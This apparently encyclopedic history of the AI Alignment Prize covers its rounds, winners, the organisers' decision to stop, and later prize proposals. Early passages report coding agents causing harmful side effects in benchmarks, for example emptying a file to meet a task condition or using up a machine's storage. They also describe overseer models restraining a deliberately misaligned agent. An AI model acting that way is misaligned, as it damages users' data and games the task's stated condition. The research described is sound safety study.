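A crude penalty for any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects in the second and third tasks, where little changed on its own. In the last task, where the world kept changing, the agent with that penalty usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase as the number of worlds grew. With too large a penalty, the agent stopped moving.

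The 2019 paper became a chapter of Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He has since come to think it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a statement of an agent's goal. In his view, rewards shape a system during training but don't define what it ends up pursuing. This weakens the case for any method that subtracts a penalty from the reward, though the penalty may still be useful in training.

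Impact measures have seen little use outside simple worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) attributes this to their need to observe the state of the environment, which an agent on the open internet can't do. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, partly avoided this problem by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjusting λ after each mistake. In their tests, the overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most work on language-model agents has looked for side effects when testing a finished system.

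Agents cause many side effects in those tests. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, capable agents caused harmful side effects, and one used up all of a machine's storage to advance its task. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 150 harmless requests to coding agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the specific damage the test checked for. Agents presumably cause such damage much less often in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks that had already led weaker agents to do harm.

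One request was for a script that would append a second file to a first, without adding the same text again if someone ran it twice. The agent met that condition by emptying the second file. A whitelist of changes between kinds of object might well have missed this, as it would have missed the magnet, because emptying a file doesn't change what kind of object it is.

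## The fourth round and the decision to stop

When Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the third-round winners on 15 July 2018, they also opened a fourth round. Entries had dropped, and they suspected that two and a half months was too short, so the new round ran until 31 December. It accepted the same kinds of work as before, provided the work was posted publicly during the round. Each participant could now submit only one entry, though it could have several parts. The organisers also said they would try to give feedback on every early entry, whereas in the previous two rounds they had only said they might. The prize pool was still at least $10,000, with a first prize of at least $5,000.

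Participation did not recover despite the longer submission period. On 20 January 2019, Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported ten entries. They awarded $20,000, twice the guaranteed pool, and ended the contest. There were two first prizes of $7,500 and two second prizes of $2,500.

### The last winners

Turner won one of the two first prizes for attainable utility preservation, the successor to his whitelist. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant shared the other for *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated posts about agents that are part of the world they reason about. In much of the theory of agents, the agent is like a person playing a video game, outside the game and safe from anything that happens in it. But a real AI runs on hardware that the world can damage or alter. *Embedded Agency* describes the problems this causes, and also the problem that the world is more complex than the agent,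 which Kosoy's incomplete models address.

Ryan Carey won a second prize for *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. One way to get it is to have the AI plan as if nobody will ever press the off-switch. The AI then has no reason to guard the switch, but it may accept bets that go badly if somebody does press it. Carey looked for ways to fix this problem and two related ones.

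Wei Dai won the other second prize for two posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Dai's premise is that humans have safety problems too. People formed their values in familiar circumstances, and those values may fail when an AI offers people new powers or arguments. Dai asked how to keep a well-meaning AI from corrupting people's values by accident, and how to defend people against AIs that do it on purpose.

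### The organisers' reasons

In their closing statement, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said the prize had stimulated a lot of good work. But participation had slowed from round to round, and they didn't think the prize was worth continuing "in its current form".

Slepnev explained more fully in the comments that he had suggested cancelling the prize and the others had agreed. His main reason was that it isn't fun to work on a project without growth, even for an important cause. He could either stop or change the prize so that it grew, and he had no good ideas for changes.

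He thought novelty had attracted many people to the first two rounds and had then worn off. The prize offered little money or prestige, and he did not believe anyone would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Ten times the money might have restored growth, but he expected it to attract mostly bad entries. Prestige was the stronger incentive, but it was hard to offer "unless you have a stash of it somewhere". The prize's prestige would also shrink as entries fell, which would reduce entries further.

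In another comment, someone who evidently ran or funded the prize called it still a good way to spend money and said the main burden was the time it took. Somebody asked whose time and apparently got no answer. LessWrong's history of the prize takes this to mean the organisers' time.

Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons he had learned, and asked people to pester him if he had not done so within a month. People did remind him, but he seems never to have published the write-up. Some time later a commenter looked through his posts since January, found nothing like it, and asked whether it existed, but nobody replied. LessWrong's history, written after 2022, still refers readers to the last announcement and its comments for the organisers' reflections.

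### Testing the reasons against the numbers

One commenter doubted that four rounds were enough to predict a continuing decline in entries. The commenter argued that the number should level off above zero, because fewer entries give each entrant a better chance of winning. If a round ever produced nothing worth a prize, the organisers could cancel at that point and lose little by having waited.

The share of entries that won a prize rose from about one in seven in the first two rounds to four in ten in the fourth. The organisers paid out about $375 per entry in the first round, $405 in the second, $833 per participant in the third and $2,000 per entry in the fourth. The better odds did not attract many new entrants.

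That is some support for Slepnev, but entrants could not have predicted the $2,000 average. They knew only that the pool would be at least $10,000, and the organisers doubled it after the deadline. An entrant who expected the third round's turnout would have estimated an average of about $800. The average also matters little to a beginner who expects to lose to professionals.

Even $2,000 was low pay for the effort involved. A commenter who worked on LessWrong had not entered because a piece with any hope of winning would have taken about a month. Christiano's own 2017 grants paid $10,000 for a month of full-time research. At that rate, Kosoy's three prizes, $11,500 in all, would have paid for about five weeks of work. Slepnev was probably right that prizes of this size alone could not persuade people to take up alignment research.

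His explanation, a spiral of falling prestige, has less support. Entries barely changed between the first and second rounds. The third round had 12 participants and the fourth had ten entries, one per participant, so those two rounds were also about level, although the fourth stayed open twice as long. Nearly all the decline came between the second and third rounds. One commenter thought the organisers had received more than they expected at the start, and that the last two rounds were a reasonable steady state for a prize of this size. That explanation fits the counts at least as well as a spiral does.

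### Why newcomers lost interest

One commenter explained the drop differently, guessing that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research entered early on, then gave up when they saw how polished the winning work was. The commenter had also felt discouraged in the second round, and would probably have stopped too if the prize had been the only motive.

The list of winners could have had this effect. Kosoy, Garrabrant and Turner won or shared eight of the 17 prizes, worth $38,000 of the $60,000, including Demski's part of the one he shared with Garrabrant. Their prizes made up $25,000 of the $30,000 awarded in the last two rounds. The timing also fits, because the big drop followed the April 2018 results, in which first prize went to a long paper by two established academics, and Garrabrant and Kosoy both won for the second time. But Slepnev's novelty effect would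 also have caused a drop at about that point, so the counts are consistent with both explanations. A commenter suggested surveying the applicants, which might have distinguished them, but nobody appears to have done so.

A comment from January 2018 makes the discouragement explanation more plausible. Responding to the first-round results from Mowshowitz and colleagues, a reader wrote that the prize had spurred them to put real effort into alignment, and that they were confident the money was not the reason. They guessed that amateurs took the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from them. If that was what attracted people, each round that professionals won would have made the sign less convincing, and more prize money would not have changed that.

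Established researchers also cared about more than the money. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote that long paper, thanked the organisers and agreed with an earlier winner, John Maxwell, that recognition mattered more. Maxwell had found comments that engaged with his ideas almost more rewarding than money. The prize did bring some recognition. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced its former intern Turner's win on the day of the results (CHAI, 2019).

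### Rewarding work that was already under way

The complaint about professionals reflected a dispute over counterfactual work, meaning work that would not have been done, or would have come later, without the prize. The dispute began in the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's second-round results. One commenter saw no point in rewarding a 67-page paper that was already in progress and happened to come out during the contest, if the aim was to stimulate research that would not otherwise happen.

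The reply almost certainly came from Christiano, since the writer described the prize money as his own. He wanted people who do high-quality alignment work to always have plenty of money. If he paid only for work that the prize had caused, he would keep more of the money and researchers would get less, which would not serve that goal. He also thought such a rule would create bad incentives, because every winner would have to make it look plausible that the prize had caused their work. He already wished people were under less pressure to do that.

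Other commenters mostly took his side. One argued that for the prize to make safety work prestigious, people had to trust that the judges rewarded usefulness, regardless of what had prompted the work. Another would ideally have selected for both, but saw no way to do this without strange side effects. The objector accepted that the boundary was fuzzy but still thought this paper was clearly on the wrong side of it. Asked to suggest a rule, the objector declined because people would optimise for whatever it measured, a problem Garrabrant had written about in his winning post from the first round.

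The dispute resumed when the prize ended. One critic felt that after the first round the prize had simply rewarded the best alignment writing of the past few months, when it should have prompted new research. The critic had lost interest and forgotten about the contest until the final results appeared. Another person had considered writing something extra for the prize but did not.

A defender countered that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway uses up money at first, but is meant to change what people expect. Once capable outsiders saw a stable stream of rewards, some would put in the effort to reach the required level, which could easily take more than a year. Anyone expecting important new work from unknown people within six months was assuming that alignment is fairly tractable and that many people can make progress on it. The defender wanted prizes to come with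 a commitment to continue for a good while, and admitted that this would take a lot of both money and trust.

The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize never made that commitment. They announced each new round only with the results of the last, and one second-round entrant hoped to finish a sequel in time for round three, "if there is one". If the defender is right, the contest ended at about the time it might have begun to affect outsiders. But the argument is hard to test, because people could use it to excuse a year of disappointing results from almost any prize.

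### What the winners said about their own work

Three winners described how they came to write their entries. Garrabrant had left *Goodhart Taxonomy* about 20% written in his drafts for months, and he thought he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He said that finishing it got him writing in public and led to the posts he had written since. Some of those posts won him second prize in the next round.

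Kosoy thought she probably would not have written her essay on the learning-theoretic agenda without the prize, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish work without substantial theorems, but the contest seemed a suitable place for it. Looking back, she considered the essay worth her time regardless of the prize.

In Turner's account, the prize played a smaller part. He had the core idea of whitelisting within an hour of starting to think about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He then worked on it for perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months, alongside his coursework and research on designing molecules. He developed it for his application to CHAI and extended it as the final project of a statistics course. His second post came from Demski's criticism of the first. He found his solution after about five hours of work, much of it on a flight, and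 spent another eight hours formalising it and making it presentable. He posted it on the last day of the round, so the deadline may have hurried him, but he did not name the prize as a motive for either post.

This is nearly the opposite of what the critics assumed. Garrabrant and Kosoy both had positions at MIRI, and both reported that the prize changed what they published. Turner was a student with no research funding during the school year, and he would apparently have done the work anyway. The prize led Garrabrant and Kosoy to write up ideas they already had. That contributes less than new research, but the organisers admired Kosoy's essay most for its clear explanation of existing ideas. These accounts are winners' recollections, given in public to the people who had paid them, and three are too few to represent all 17 prizes.

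Turner was also a counterexample to the LessWrong commenter's impression that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had the financial support to do so. He had paid for his own time by working as a teaching assistant.

### Proposals for a better prize

Turner's account of working in his spare time reminded Slepnev of his own start and helped change his mind about prizes. He now thought money would do more good if it brought new people into the field. He thought a contest was the wrong tool for this, because beginners need gradual rewards and a contest offers a single high-stakes gamble. He suggested something closer to a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

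But mentors were scarce. Several commenters believed that most people able to mentor already did, and one warned against paying them to do more because mentoring competes with their own research. That commenter preferred that mentors take on teams and that people from other fields teach general research skills. Kosoy offered about four hours a week of her time. Another suggestion was a prize of a few thousand dollars that each person could win only once. Past winners would then earn smaller sums whenever someone they mentored won.

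Other commenters wanted to keep a prize but change its design. One suggested accepting nominations so that authors did not have to put themselves forward. Another, who had missed the last deadline, proposed a contest every two years. The most detailed proposal called for two prizes. One would aim to raise the field's prestige, as famous prizes do elsewhere. The other would run continuously and pay for work as soon as it passed a quality threshold, minus any salary or grant the author had already received for it. Under that rule, the MIRI researchers would have received little or nothing from the second prize, and they might not have written the posts they credited to the contest.

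A related suggestion was that prizes might work if they paid enough, often enough, for a productive researcher to live on. The person who made it felt that nobody had tried hard enough with large sums. A contest in early 2022 provides a partial test. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, offered prizes for ways to make an AI report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to LessWrong, the contest received 197 entries, had 32 winners and paid out $274,000.

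That is almost 14 times what the fourth round paid, for nearly 20 times as many entries. The payout per entry was about $1,400, less than the fourth round's $2,000, so people evidently didn't enter because of a high average payout. Slepnev had expected large sums to attract mostly bad entries. About 16% of the ELK entries won, roughly the same share as in the first round of 2017, which does not suggest a collapse in quality, though the judges applied a different standard. Besides paying more in total, the ELK contest set one well-defined problem, had a research organisation behind it, and came four years later, when many more people were interested in alignment.

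More recent proposals face some of the same difficulties. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, considers a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, but doubts that one big final award suits a field that will probably advance in many small steps. Regular prizes for the best safety papers at conferences would avoid this problem, but the judging would be subjective and take up experts' time. Delaney also suggests limiting prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, because outsiders have more use for the money. In 2026 most alignment research outside those companies depends on grants and fellowships from philanthropic funders and government bodies, and prizes play only a small part.
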